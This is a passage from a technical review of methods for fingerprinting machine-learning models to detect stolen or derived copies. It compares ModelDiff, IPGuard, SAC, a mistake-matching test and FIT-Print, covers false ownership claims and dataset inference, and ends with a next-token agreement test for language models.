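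Shao and colleagues later tested ModelDiff on models with the same two designs, trained on the same flower and dog images. It recognised all 12 transferred models and 4 of 8 surrogates, and it wrongly flagged 4% of 144 comparisons with independent models as related. The independent models came from three other sources, each of which differed from the tested source in task or design. The 4% is therefore weak evidence of how often ModelDiff would wrongly flag a rival's model with the same design and task.

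### Models from Android apps

Li and colleagues also tried ModelDiff on models that other people had built. Their source model was a public MobileNetV2 that many app developers use as a starting point. They downloaded 20,000 popular apps from Google Play and found 149 with at least one model in TFLite, a common format for running networks on phones. They kept the 35 models that took images of the same size as the source model did.

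ModelDiff produced a vector for each of the 35 models, but nobody knew which of them derived from the public network. As a proxy, Li and colleagues checked whether the file name contained "MobileNet". The models with such names formed a group close to the source. This shows that the method runs on real models, but it isn't good evidence that the method detects ancestry. MobileNet is an architecture, so a developer who trained one from scratch would probably use the same file name. The grouping could therefore reflect shared design, shared weights or both, and the study gives neither a true-positive nor a false-positive rate.

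### Lineage closeness

ModelDiff measures how much a model's output changes when the image changes. Tang and colleagues instead measure how much the image must change before the label changes, as Tramèr and colleagues had done in their study of transfer. Tang's group wanted a score that also shows how heavily someone has altered a model.

1. For each test image *x*, calculate the source model's gradient and keep only the sign of each of its numbers. This gives the direction of the move.
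2. Move the image in that direction until the source changes its label, and call the distance *d*_f. Moving in the same direction, find the distance *d*_g at which the suspect changes its label.
3. Count the image as a match if the two models give it the same label at the start and the same new label after the change. An image that has to move more than 1 unit doesn't count.
4. Calculate the matching rate *M*, and the average difference *d* between *d*_f and *d*_g over the images that match. The closeness score is

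*s* = (1 − *d*) × *M*.

If 80 of 100 images match and the average difference is 0.05, the score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If 20 match and the average difference is 0.1, the score is 0.18. In practice the score may depend mostly on the matching rate. If both boundaries always lie within 0.1 units of the image, the average difference can't exceed 0.1, so the first factor is at least 0.9.

The method needs only labels from the suspect model, though finding the model's decision boundary takes several queries per image. The test images are unaltered photographs from the source model's training data. Tang and colleagues discard photographs that fail to match on lightly altered copies of the source or that match on independent models. This resembles the filter for conferrable examples. They then choose the 100 remaining photographs that differ most from one another.

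Unlike ModelDiff, this method needs the suspect's training data when the suspect has different labels. The tester uses that data to retrain the source model for the suspect's task, then compares the result with the suspect. This is easy in an experiment on public photographs of flowers, but a real accuser would rarely have a rival's training data, and the experiments don't show how well substitute photographs would work.

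Tang and colleagues extended ModelReuse to 136 models, adding fine-tuned models and models hardened by adversarial training, and tested 198 pairs. They set the threshold at 0.35 using a separate group of 24 models.

| | Pairs | Closeness score | IPGuard | ModelDiff, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned or quantised | 56 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned | 28 | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Hardened | 14 | 100% | 79% | 100% |
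| Transferred to a new task | 14 | 100% | not possible | 100% |
| Distilled | 14 | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 72 | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| All | 198 | 97% | 79% | 74% |

(The percentages are the shares of pairs that each method classified correctly.)

The closeness score made five errors, all on distilled models. But the comparison with ModelDiff is unfair, because Tang and colleagues fitted their own method's threshold to reference models and gave ModelDiff a fixed one. ModelDiff made no errors on derived models, so with a higher threshold it might have avoided many of its false alarms and still missed few derived models.

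There were no false alarms among 72 unrelated pairs, so the actual false-positive rate for pairs like these is probably below about 4%. The true-positive rate doesn't cover the kind of model ModelDiff had missed. All the distilled models had the source's architecture and had learned from its internal features, so the benchmark contains no surrogates trained on outputs alone.

Heavier alterations generally lowered the score, as Tang and colleagues had intended. They also compared models derived separately from the same source. Pairs of these siblings scored lower than a source and its direct descendant, but clearly higher than unrelated models. An accuser whose own classifier was built from a public network would therefore need reference models built from that same network.

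### From classifiers to other vision models

A thief can also turn a classifier into an object detector, which draws boxes around the things it recognises, or a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares these different outputs by reducing each one to a list of the classes in the image.

The fingerprint is ten groups of ten altered photographs. The owner alters each group so that the source model reports the same classes for all ten images, while independently trained classifiers disagree about them. If the source isn't a classifier, the owner first adds a classifying layer. The tester then checks how consistent the suspect's lists are within each group. Like ModelDiff, the method compares a model's outputs with one another, so the tester doesn't have to match them directly with the source's.

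Geng and colleagues tested all six changes of task between classification, detection and segmentation on each of three collections of photographs, with 50 derived and 50 independent models in each case. The average AUC was above 0.8 in all 18 cases and at least 0.97 in 13 of them. When they pruned the copied layers before changing the task, the average fell as low as 0.74.

The suspect must still recognise the same classes as the source, so this method couldn't link a general classifier to a flower classifier if they had no classes in common. It also has the usual difficulty with distillation. Among models that kept their original task, it ranked every fine-tuned or pruned copy of a classifier above every independent model, but its AUC for distilled classifiers was between 0.45 and 0.56, about chance.

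## A simple test on the source model's mistakes

IPGuard, conferrable examples and ModelDiff all rely on specially altered images. Godinot and colleagues compared these methods with a test that needs only ordinary photographs. The tester picks photographs that the source model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. In their experiments, this test recognised altered copies about as well as IPGuard and ModelDiff, and far more of the surrogates trained on labels.

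### How the test works

1. The owner collects photographs whose correct labels are known, preferably ones that the source model didn't train on.
2. The owner runs the source model on them and keeps those it labels wrongly.
3. The owner picks one of these at random and sends it to the suspect.
4. If the suspect gives the same wrong label, the owner flags it.

If the source model calls a certain daisy a rose, the suspect matches only if it also calls that daisy a rose. "Tulip" would also be wrong, but it wouldn't count as a match. In practice, the owner uses many photographs and calculates a matching rate.

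Godinot and colleagues named the test the Anna Karenina heuristic, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which happy families are all alike and unhappy ones differ. Similarly, competent classifiers agree when they are right but tend to make different mistakes.

The test needs only the labels that each model outputs, so an outsider who can query both services could run it, unlike IPGuard. The suspect's owner also can't filter out the test images by looking for signs of tampering. But both models must use the same set of labels, and a very accurate source model makes few mistakes. To find 100 mistakes by a model that is right 99% of the time, a tester needs about 10,000 labelled photographs.

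*FBI* (2022) had already tested models on unaltered images and reported high success rates in experiments on more than 1,000 ImageNet classifiers. Its score uses mutual information, which measures how much one model's answers help predict another's.

### Why a different model should fail the test

Suppose the source model and an independent model each label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and they give different labels on 150. Whenever they disagree on a photograph that the source gets right, the independent model must be wrong, and it is wrong on only 100 photographs. So at least 50 of the disagreements are on photographs that the source gets wrong, which means the independent model repeats at most half of the source's 100 mistakes.

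The general proof by Godinot and colleagues follows the same steps. Let α be the source's accuracy, α′ the suspect's accuracy, and δ the share of all inputs on which the two models give different labels. Let δ_C be the share of the source's mistakes on which they differ.

1. Split the disagreements into those where the source is wrong and those where it is right. Their shares of all inputs add up to δ.
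2. Where the models differ and the source is right, the suspect is wrong. The second share is therefore at most 1 − α′.
3. The first share is then at least δ − (1 − α′).
4. Divide by 1 − α, the share of inputs that the source gets wrong:

δ_C ≥ (δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

With α = α′ = 0.90 and δ = 0.15, the bound is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. If the owner draws ten of the source's mistakes independently, the probability that such a model matches all ten is at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

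The bound can be tightened. Suppose the independent model repeats *r* of the source's 100 mistakes. The models then differ on the other 100 − *r*, and the independent model can make at most 100 − *r* errors elsewhere. The disagreements therefore number at most 2 × (100 − *r*), and since there are 150 of them, *r* can't exceed 25. The models differ on at least 75% of the source's mistakes, and the probability of ten matches in ten falls to about one in a million. In symbols, the tighter bound is δ_C ≥ (δ + α′ − α) / (2(1 − α)).

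The original bound is zero or negative, and so uninformative, when δ is no larger than 1 − α′. Two models that are each 90% accurate must disagree on more than 10% of inputs for it to be useful. For a weaker competitor that is 80% accurate, with δ still 0.15, the original bound is −0.5 and the stronger version gives 0.25. This competitor could therefore repeat up to 75% of the source's mistakes and have up to a 6% chance of matching ten times out of ten.

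As with language models, ambiguous items or wrong official labels can make independent models share that many mistakes.

A more basic limitation is that the proof doesn't assume the suspect is independent. It holds for any model that differs from the source, including a surrogate. A surrogate with 90% accuracy that disagrees with the source on 15% of inputs can't repeat more than a quarter of the source's mistakes either. The bound therefore shows that the test can distinguish a model from a different one. Experiments are needed to determine whether surrogates repeat more of the source's mistakes than independent models do.

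### What repetition achieves

An exact copy gives the source's label on every input, so it matches on every query and the test always flags it. The only possible error is a false alarm, which has probability 1 − δ_C on a single query. If the owner flags a suspect only when all *k* queries match, the probability of a false alarm falls to (1 − δ_C)ᵏ, and exact copies are still always flagged.

Godinot and colleagues propose a majority vote over the repeated queries. The vote works only if an independent model differs from the source on more than half of the source's mistakes. If an independent model shares 60% of them, more queries make the vote more likely to flag it.

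Altered copies and surrogates don't match the source on every query, so a rule that requires a perfect score would miss many of them. The owner needs a lower threshold on the matching rate. Suppose surrogates repeat 70% of the source's mistakes and independent models repeat 45%. With ten queries, chance typically moves a model's matching rate by about 15 percentage points, so the two groups overlap. With 100 queries, chance moves it by about 5 points, and the groups hardly overlap.

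More queries don't help if the models themselves vary so much that some surrogates repeat fewer of the source model's mistakes than some independent models do. This may be why most of the methods that Godinot and colleagues tried stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries.

### Taking the methods apart

Godinot and colleagues compared the options for each of a test's three parts (queries, representation and detection) to find out which part matters most.

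The queries can be random images, adversarial images, images that the source model gets wrong, or many variants of each photograph. The representation can be the raw answers, a comparison within each pair of answers, or a comparison of every answer with every other. To detect derived models, the tester either sets a threshold on the distance between the two models' representations or trains a classifier.

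| Method | Queries | Representation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple test | The source's mistakes | Labels | Threshold on the matching rate |
| IPGuard | Adversarial images | Labels | Threshold on the matching rate |
| ModelDiff | Photographs and their adversarial versions | Distance within each pair | Threshold on the similarity of the two lists |
| SAC | The source's mistakes, or mixed images | Similarity of every answer to every other | Threshold on the average difference |

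They then recombined the parts of four existing methods into about 100 new ones. They report on a poster that the representation made little difference, but that using the source's mistakes as queries greatly improved existing methods. IPGuard, for example, flagged ten percentage points more of the derived models in the ModelReuse collection when it started its search for adversarial images from photographs the source had got wrong.

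### SAC, the correlation method

*Are You Stealing My Model?* compared IPGuard with conferrable examples and showed that both failed on hardened surrogates. It also introduced SAC (sample correlation), which relies on the idea that if the source model gives two images similar answers, a derived model will tend to do so too, even if its labels for them differ from the source's.

1. The tester sends *n* images to the source and records the label probabilities for each.
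2. For every two images *i* and *j*, the tester calculates the cosine similarity between the two answers, *C*ᵢⱼ. The result is an *n* × *n* table.
3. The tester makes the same table, *C*′, for the suspect.
4. The distance between the models is the average difference between the tables, (1/*n*²) Σᵢⱼ |*C*ᵢⱼ − *C*′ᵢⱼ|. The tester flags the suspect if this is below a threshold.

Here is an invented example with three images.

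| Model | Images 1 and 2 | Images 1 and 3 | Images 2 and 3 | Distance from the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Derived | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

For the derived model, the differences add up to 0.2. Each pair appears twice in the table and each image matches itself perfectly, so the distance is 2 × 0.2 / 9, or about 0.04. Like ModelDiff, SAC compares a model's answers only with one another, so it can handle a suspect model with different labels.

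One version, SAC-w, uses photographs that the source model and several surrogates trained by the owner all misclassify. The owner can also discard any that independent models get wrong, much as in the filter for conferrable examples. The other version, SAC-m, trains no extra models. It pastes a patch of one photograph into another and may flip the result, producing images hard enough that independent models disagree about them. Preparing a CIFAR-10 fingerprint took about 40 minutes with SAC-w and under five seconds with SAC-m.

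On CIFAR-10, SAC-w reached an AUC of 1.00 for every kind of derived model. SAC-m did too, except on hardened surrogates, where it reached 0.92. In further experiments, SAC-m reached 0.95 for surrogates trained on labels from both Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-100.

The filtering with surrogates seems to matter. When the researchers used only the source's own mistakes, the AUC was 0.88 for surrogates trained on labels and 0.75 for hardened ones, no better than with ordinary photographs. But they started with just 100 photographs, which would contain about 13 mistakes at the source's accuracy of 87%. That is too few for a fair test.

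SAC can also work when the suspect returns only labels. The tester then replaces each label with a list of probabilities that gives that label nearly all the weight. With this change, the AUC stayed at 1.00 for derived models that kept the original task. But it fell from 1.00 to 0 for copies whose layers were all retrained for ten new classes, so every independent model looked more like the source than any copy did.

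### Copies are easy and surrogates are hard

Godinot and colleagues compared the simple test with existing methods on two collections of models, ModelReuse and SACBench, their name for the CIFAR-10 models from the SAC study. Each method had 100 queries. The table shows the share of derived models that each method flagged at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Derived model | Random images | IPGuard | ModelDiff | ZestOfLIME | Simple test | SAC |
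|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantised | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transferred | 48% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned | 71% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| Surrogate trained on probabilities | 46% | 64% | 59% | 74% | 78% | 81% |
| Surrogate trained on labels | 7% | 12% | 14% | 38% | 46% | 59% |
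| Surrogate trained on labels, then hardened | 6% | 2% | 16% | 29% | 92% | 100% |

(ZestOfLIME sends many variants of each photograph. It normally needs at least 1,000 queries, so a limit of 100 puts it at a disadvantage.)

Nearly every method recognised copies and fine-tuned models. The methods differed mainly on surrogates, where the choice of queries had a large effect. Among surrogates trained on labels, 7% were detected using random images and 46% using images the source model had got wrong. A test with no information would detect 5%. This fits the idea that a surrogate learns some of the source's mistakes along with its correct answers.

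The last two rows look odd because hardening a surrogate should not make it easier to recognise. The simple test and SAC probably have higher figures for hardened surrogates because SACBench is easier for them. Only SACBench contains hardened surrogates, while both collections contain ordinary ones trained on labels.

In a search where few suspects are surrogates trained on labels, a flag from even the best test would be weak evidence. If one suspect in ten is such a surrogate, only 57% of the models that SAC flags are derived from the source model, compared with 51% for the simple test and 21% for IPGuard. If half the suspects are surrogates, the shares rise to 92%, 90% and 71%.

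### Why SACBench favoured SAC

SAC was the only method whose true-positive rate differed much between the two collections, and it did better on its own, SACBench. To find out why, Godinot and colleagues compared every pair of models by δ_C, the rate at which the two disagree on inputs the source gets wrong. In SACBench, δ_C varied little and separated related pairs from unrelated ones well, but in ModelReuse the two groups overlapped heavily. SAC uses the source's mistakes as queries, so it naturally does well on a collection where those mistakes already separate the groups.

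The variety may be low because SACBench's 20 independent CIFAR-10 models share just four network designs. Twenty models from different developers would probably vary more. SACBench also includes hardened surrogates, which put methods based on adversarial images at a disadvantage.

If the test wrongly flags one of 20 independent models, its measured false-positive rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

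A follow-up study of SAC by Guan (2024) shows how unreliable a threshold picked by the tester can be. The study used only four independent models for each method and set the threshold at the score of the one most similar to the source. By the formula from the ModelDiff section, a fifth independent model of the same kind has a one in five chance of crossing such a threshold.

The results fit this. On CIFAR-10, IPGuard had an AUC of 1.00 for fine-tuned copies, so it caught all 20 at this threshold. But its F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, was only 0.83. With no misses, that implies a precision of about 71%, or roughly eight false alarms among the 20 independent models. The same calculation gives no false alarms for Guan's new version of SAC on CIFAR-10, and about two on photographs of facial expressions.

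### What easy benchmarks did to earlier claims

Until recently, researchers usually tested each new method on their own collection of models, as *NaturalFinger* (Yang and Lai, 2023) points out. The overall score then depends heavily on the share of easy cases in the collection. Based on the figures in the table above, if a collection had nine fine-tuned copies for every surrogate trained on labels, IPGuard would flag 91% of the derived models and the simple test 95%, so the two would look almost equally good. With equal numbers of copies and surrogates, IPGuard would flag 56% and the simple test 73%.

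ModelDiff's 91.7% on ModelReuse is such an average, since all its errors were on surrogates. Godinot and colleagues concluded that the existing benchmarks either don't distinguish between methods or are so easy that the simple test solves them. Good results on them are therefore poor evidence that a complicated method is worth using.

They also regard copies and fine-tuned models as solved cases, but later results contradict this for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues ran the simple test on their 120 derived and 120 independent CIFAR-10 models. Its AUC was 0.999 for pruned copies, 0.848 for fine-tuned models, and not far above chance for hardened copies (0.627) and distilled models (0.616).

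Geng and colleagues report overall AUCs of 0.71 to 0.87 for the test on five image collections. But they describe it as making adversarial examples from misclassified images, so they may have run a different version. This could explain why the test did worse than chance on hardened copies from CIFAR-100, with an AUC of 0.22.

The simple test can also fail badly when a task has only two possible answers. Guan tried a version of it on face verification, in which a model predicts whether two photographs show the same person. The average AUC was 0.44, and for copies fine-tuned in all layers it was 0. Because there is only one wrong answer, every model that also gets a pair wrong gives the same answer as the source. An independent model can therefore match the source more often than a copy does just by being less accurate.

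The true-positive rate is easier to estimate than the false-positive rate, because an owner can make as many derived models as needed by altering the source. The false-positive rate depends on independent models, which include anything that anyone else might train, and Godinot and colleagues call this rate intractable on their poster.

Yang and Lai tried to make the independent models in their own collection, FingerBench, a harder test. It contains 63 models made from the source, counting the source itself, and 91 independent ones. To make 63 of the independent models, they trained a network of the source's design on the other half of the training data, then altered it in all the ways they had altered the source. A test therefore can't succeed on these models just by detecting whether a model has been pruned or hardened.

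With heavier adversarial training, IPGuard's matching rate on the real copies fell to about zero. Yang and Lai's own method generates natural-looking images that derived and independent models label differently, and its matching rate on the copies fell only slightly. But its rate on the independent counterparts rose, even though they were trained on different photographs than the source, which would make a false accusation more likely.

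## False ownership claims against independent models

IPGuard and conferrable examples both assume that the accuser makes the fingerprint honestly. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that a dishonest accuser can prepare a fingerprint that independent models will match, even if those models don't exist yet. Their tests included Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

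### The procedure that 16 schemes share

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes for proving ownership, 11 that plant a watermark and five that use a fingerprint. All of them fit one procedure, which involves an accuser, the owner of the suspect model and a judge.

1. The accuser chooses test inputs and a label for each, normally a wrong label that the source model gives and other models don't.
2. The accuser publishes a timestamped commitment to the source model, the inputs and the labels. A commitment is a short code computed from these files. It doesn't reveal them, but anyone who later receives the files can check that they produce the same code.
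3. In a dispute, the accuser gives the files to the judge, who checks that the commitment is valid and older than any commitment to the suspect model.
4. The judge runs the inputs through both models and calculates each one's matching rate. If both rates exceed a threshold *T*, the judge accepts the claim.

Most descriptions of the schemes don't mention a timestamp. Liu and colleagues added one to make false claims harder, because it stops an accuser from tailoring the inputs to a rival's model after studying it. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), which proposes a fingerprint for language models, similarly uses a commitment to stop an owner from searching for a secret key that happens to fit someone else's model.

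A timestamp shows when the accuser chose the inputs, but not how. Adversarial examples often transfer between independent models, so an accuser can choose inputs that most models trained for the task get wrong in the same way. The source model and the rival's model then both match, and the accuser's timestamped commitment is valid and old enough. The procedure doesn't reveal that most other models would match too. The same inputs could support claims against many competitors, including some who haven't trained their models yet.

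### Who gains from each threshold

Liu and colleagues compare three ways to set the threshold *T*. The low threshold is the highest matching rate among several independent models. The high threshold is the lowest rate among several models extracted from the source, and the middle one is halfway between the two. For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, the three thresholds were 28%, 87% and 57.5%.

A low threshold helps both honest and dishonest accusers, because few real copies escape detection and a competitor's model can exceed the threshold by chance. A high threshold protects competitors, but a thief then only has to alter the copy somewhat more than the judge altered the extracted models. Liu and colleagues consider the middle threshold the most sensible in practice. *LiteGuard* (2026) describes the same trade-off and recommends treating a match as preliminary evidence.

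The threshold in these experiments is higher than real surrogates would produce, because the extracted models were made by briefly fine-tuning the source model on its own labels, which keeps them very close to it. Surrogates trained from scratch would probably match the source less often, which would lower the threshold and make false claims easier.

All three thresholds are also weak because the judge has to fix *T* before receiving any claim, and so calculates it with the judge's own source model and inputs. The 28% is how often independent models match on honestly made inputs, but they may match far more often on the accuser's inputs. Nikolić and colleagues avoid this problem by using control models that answer the same prompts as the suspect.

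### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Rekognition

Liu and colleagues made false ownership claims under six schemes: four watermarks, conferrable examples and dataset inference, which tests the suspect for traces of the source's training data. Each claim used 100 inputs. In the hardest setting, the source and the suspect had different designs and shared no training images. The table shows how often the independent suspect matched in that setting, with the middle and high thresholds in brackets.

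| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ten classes) | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi: unrelated images with wrong labels | 94% (29, 48) | 73% (24, 32) | 68% (42, 59) |
| EWE: marks tied to ordinary features | 69% (33, 64) | 88% (38, 63) | 68% (3, 2) |
| Li: marks hidden in ordinary-looking images | 94% (62, 100) | 73% (65, 100) | 68% (56, 56) |
| DAWN: false answers to some customers' queries | 69% (39, 76) | 88% (43, 82) | 68% (26, 45) |
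| Conferrable examples | 94% (58, 87) | 73% (30, 46) | 68% (29, 36) |

(Many of the rates are identical because the same kind of altered image works against several schemes.)

Every false claim passed the middle threshold, and 12 of the 15 passed the high one. Two of the three failures were under Li's scheme, where the extracted models matched perfectly and so set the threshold at 100%. For dataset inference, which measures an effect size instead of a matching rate, false claims reached at least 98.6% of the maximum in every setting, and no threshold was above 90%.

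False claims were generally easier to make when the two models shared a design or training data. Under DAWN on CIFAR-10, the matching rate rose from 69% to 100% when the models had the same design. An accuser whose own model was only 75% accurate on CIFAR-10 could still pass the middle threshold of every scheme against a suspect model that was 86% accurate.

The source model in the Rekognition test was a classifier trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits. Liu and colleagues knew nothing about the design or training data of Amazon's model. Rekognition labelled faces as female or male and gave the stored wrong label for 68% of the altered portraits. It rated one portrait 99.8% likely to be female before the alteration and 99.9% likely to be male afterwards, though a person could still see the face clearly.

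This result is partly due to an easy task. It has only two labels, as in face verification, so every mistake is a match. Two of the watermarks also had thresholds that couldn't identify real copies, so passing those thresholds proves little. Under Li's scheme, independent face classifiers matched on 55% of honest inputs and extracted ones on 56%. Under EWE, extracted classifiers matched less often than independent ones. The other three watermarks and fingerprints in the table separated extracted models from independent ones, so the false claims against them are more convincing.

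The study used one suspect model per setting and averaged the results over five runs. It therefore shows that false claims can work, but does not establish what share of competitors' models they would implicate.

### What a judge could check

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and run the accuser's inputs through them. If the test flags all of these models as stolen, the judge rejects the claim.

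Suppose a judge tests an ownership claim by training five independent models and checking whether the claimant's inputs implicate them too. Rejecting the claim only if all five match seems too lenient. If dishonest inputs implicate half of all independent models and the results are independent, all five match only 3% of the time, so the claim usually survives. Rejecting the claim if any of the five matches would stop it 97% of the time, but if honest inputs implicate 5% of independent models, this rule would also reject 23% of honest claims. Comparing the suspect's matching rate with those of the five models would be better than either rule, provided that the models resemble the suspect.

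The check also depends on the timestamp. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model whose owner had timestamped it. If the suspect model has no timestamp, an accuser could tailor the inputs to that model alone, and the judge could not detect this with their own models. An accuser who brings many disputes could also learn about the judge's models and choose inputs that avoid detection, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them.

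Alternatively, the judge could make the inputs. For a fingerprint, the judge can do this after a dispute arises, because the owner only has to register the source model beforehand, but for a watermark, the judge would have to take part before every release. *iSeal* (2025), a scheme for language models, has the judge assign both the queries and the expected responses. Having the judge make the inputs doesn't help with dataset inference, because the accuser can manipulate the training data that the test relies on.

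A competitor could also harden its model with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the matching rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, below the middle threshold for conferrable examples but still above the one for Adi's watermark. However, it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long, so this defense burdens the innocent party.

Asokan (2025), a co-author of the study, reviewed these remedies in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*. He wrote that having the judge make the inputs is a bottleneck and that having the judge verify them is resource-intensive. He concluded that robustness against false accusations still needs improvement.

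### Fingerprints with a fixed target

Shao and colleagues extended the objection to methods that compare patterns in a model's answers. Their dishonest images were unusually easy, so competent models all classify them correctly and with high confidence, which makes the models' answers look alike. Under ModelDiff, the distance between the source and independent models on dog photographs fell from 0.131 to 0.093, less than the average of 0.108 for derived models. Under ZestOfLIME, it fell from 0.177 to 0.114, but derived models were still closer, at 0.095. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) also list false claims among the weaknesses of existing fingerprints for language models.

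Shao and colleagues argue that these methods are vulnerable because they accept any similarity between two models' answers. In FIT-Print, their alternative, the owner must also register a target pattern of 256 bits, such as a small black-and-white logo. The owner alters the test images until the answers of the source and some derived models produce this pattern. In the version based on ModelDiff, each bit comes from a model's answers to a photograph and its altered version. The bit is 1 if the cosine similarity between the two answers is at least 0.92, and −1 otherwise. The judge computes the suspect's bits in the same way and counts how many differ from the registered pattern.

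To set the threshold, Shao and colleagues assume that an independent model matches each bit with probability 1/2. The probability of at most *e* errors in *k* bits is then

Σ C(*k*, *d*) (1/2)ᵏ, summed from *d* = 0 to *e*,

where C(*k*, *d*) is the number of ways to choose which *d* bits are wrong. An independent model would get about 128 of the 256 bits wrong. They allow up to 80 errors, which gives a false-alarm probability of about one in a billion.

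In the tests where ModelDiff had missed half the surrogates, both versions of FIT-Print flagged all 48 derived models and gave no false alarms. IPGuard wrongly flagged 31% of the comparisons with independent models, and SAC wrongly flagged 40%. Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser who used independent models to make the fingerprint more transferable. The independent models' error rates hardly changed and stayed above the threshold.

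These results are encouraging, but they don't settle the objection. The proof assumes that independent models match no more often than chance, but a dishonest accuser chooses inputs to make them match more often. The accuser also chooses the pattern, and ordinary models may produce some patterns more easily than others. A judge could instead assign the pattern at random. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance to false claims.

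The assumption can fail even when the accuser is honest. When the suspect returned only its top label, independent models got an average of 36.9% of the bits wrong in one version and 39.9% in the other, instead of the assumed 50%. If each bit is independently wrong with probability 0.369, the chance of 80 or fewer errors is about 3.5% rather than one in a billion, though the experiment had no false alarms. *BlackCATT* (2026), a watermarking scheme for models that several data owners train together, relies on a similar assumption. Its experiments, which included 250 independently trained models, suggest that the assumption isn't strictly true but can be a reasonable approximation.

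### Honest accusers and similar training data

An honest accuser can also make a false claim. Dataset inference relies on a model's tendency to place its own training images further from its decision boundaries than new images. If the owner finds that the suspect model does this with the source model's private training images, the owner concludes that the suspect derives from the source or its data.

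Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that this test can flag models trained on entirely different images of the same kind. In their simplest case, both models are linear, each has *m* training images, *D* of the features are pure noise, and the owner tests *k* private images. The probability of a false alarm is then

1 − Φ(½ √(*kD* / 2*m*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. An independent model treats private and public images alike on average, so any difference is chance, and a small sample leaves plenty of room for chance. With 50,000 training images and ten noise features, the false-alarm probability is 49% if the owner tests ten images and still 31% with 10,000. More noise features would make the test more reliable, but under the same assumptions a model with 1,000 of them could be right at most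 62% of the time.

In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) found false ownership claims in larger networks. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves, then fine-tuned a public VGG16 network on one half and a public ResNet18 on the other. Neither model used the other's weights, outputs or fine-tuning images. Dataset inference still identified each as stolen from the other, with p-values of 10⁻²⁸ and 10⁻⁴⁸. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, so chance is very unlikely to be the explanation, but the p-values don't show that copying is. Zhu and colleagues think the two models learned the same general features from similar photographs.

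They found the same problem with models built on CLIP, a large public network that links images and text. In their ImageNet experiment, dataset inference gave an independent model a confidence score of 0.54, the same score it gave a direct copy of the source, so no threshold could have separated the two. Liu and colleagues' thresholds also suggest this problem. With honest inputs on CIFAR-10, independent models reached 90% of the maximum effect, while extracted ones reached only 73%.

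Zhu and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a version of the source that they retrained to disrupt what it had learned from particular images. This is meant to cancel out features that any model would learn from similar data. The method recognised all six kinds of derived model on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and flagged neither independent model. But there was only one independent model for each collection, and both had learned from different image collections or classes than the source, which made them easier cases than the models trained on two halves of CIFAR-10.

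A planted watermark largely avoids this kind of error, because a competitor's training data won't contain the mark. In *DeepTracer* (2025), models trained on data similar or identical to the source's matched the watermark at most 1% of the time, far below the 20% threshold. But watermarks don't rule out false claims by a dishonest accuser, since four of the six schemes under which Liu and colleagues made such claims were watermarks.

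## Next-token agreement tested against control models

Language models produce open-ended text, so Nikolić and colleagues compare only the first token that each model adds to an unfinished sentence. Most models learn from much of the same public text, so two of them often choose the same token even when neither derives from the other. The test therefore flags the suspect model only if it agrees with the source model significantly more often than with every control model.

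### From prompts to a verdict

Five popular language models wrote the prompts, which are unfinished English sentences of 5 to 20 words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". A prompt like "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue it with "be".

1. The tester picks *T* prompts at random and sends them to the suspect, the source and *m* controls.
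2. The tester records each model's most likely next token. If a service adds randomness to its answers, the tester repeats each prompt and takes the most frequent token.
3. The tester calculates μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the source, and μᵢ, the share on which it agrees with control *i*.
4. For each control, the tester checks whether μ exceeds μᵢ by more than luck in the choice of prompts could explain.

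Each check weighs two hypotheses about the agreement over all prompts of this kind, not just those in the sample:

*H*₀: μ ≤ μᵢ, and *H*₁: μ > μᵢ.

Nikolić and colleagues use a z-test for comparing two proportions. Its standard form is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *T*),

where *p̄* is the average of μ and μᵢ. The numerator is the source's lead over the control, and the denominator is the typical size of a lead that comes from the choice of prompts alone. A larger z gives a smaller p-value.

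The more checks are made, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. If the source had no real lead over any of 20 controls and the checks were independent, at least one lead would still be significant at the 5% level 64% of the time. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this. It sorts the p-values of the *m* checks from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.

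Here is an example with invented counts. The tester sends 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees with the source on 460.

| Control | Agreements with the suspect | Source's lead | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 330 | 13 points | 5.95 | about 0.000000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 380 | 8 points | 3.62 | 0.00015 | 0.025 |
| A | 400 | 6 points | 2.71 | 0.0034 | 0.050 |

All three p-values are below their limits, so the test flags the suspect. If control A had agreed on 430 prompts instead, its z would be 1.35 and its p-value 0.09, and the test would not flag the suspect.

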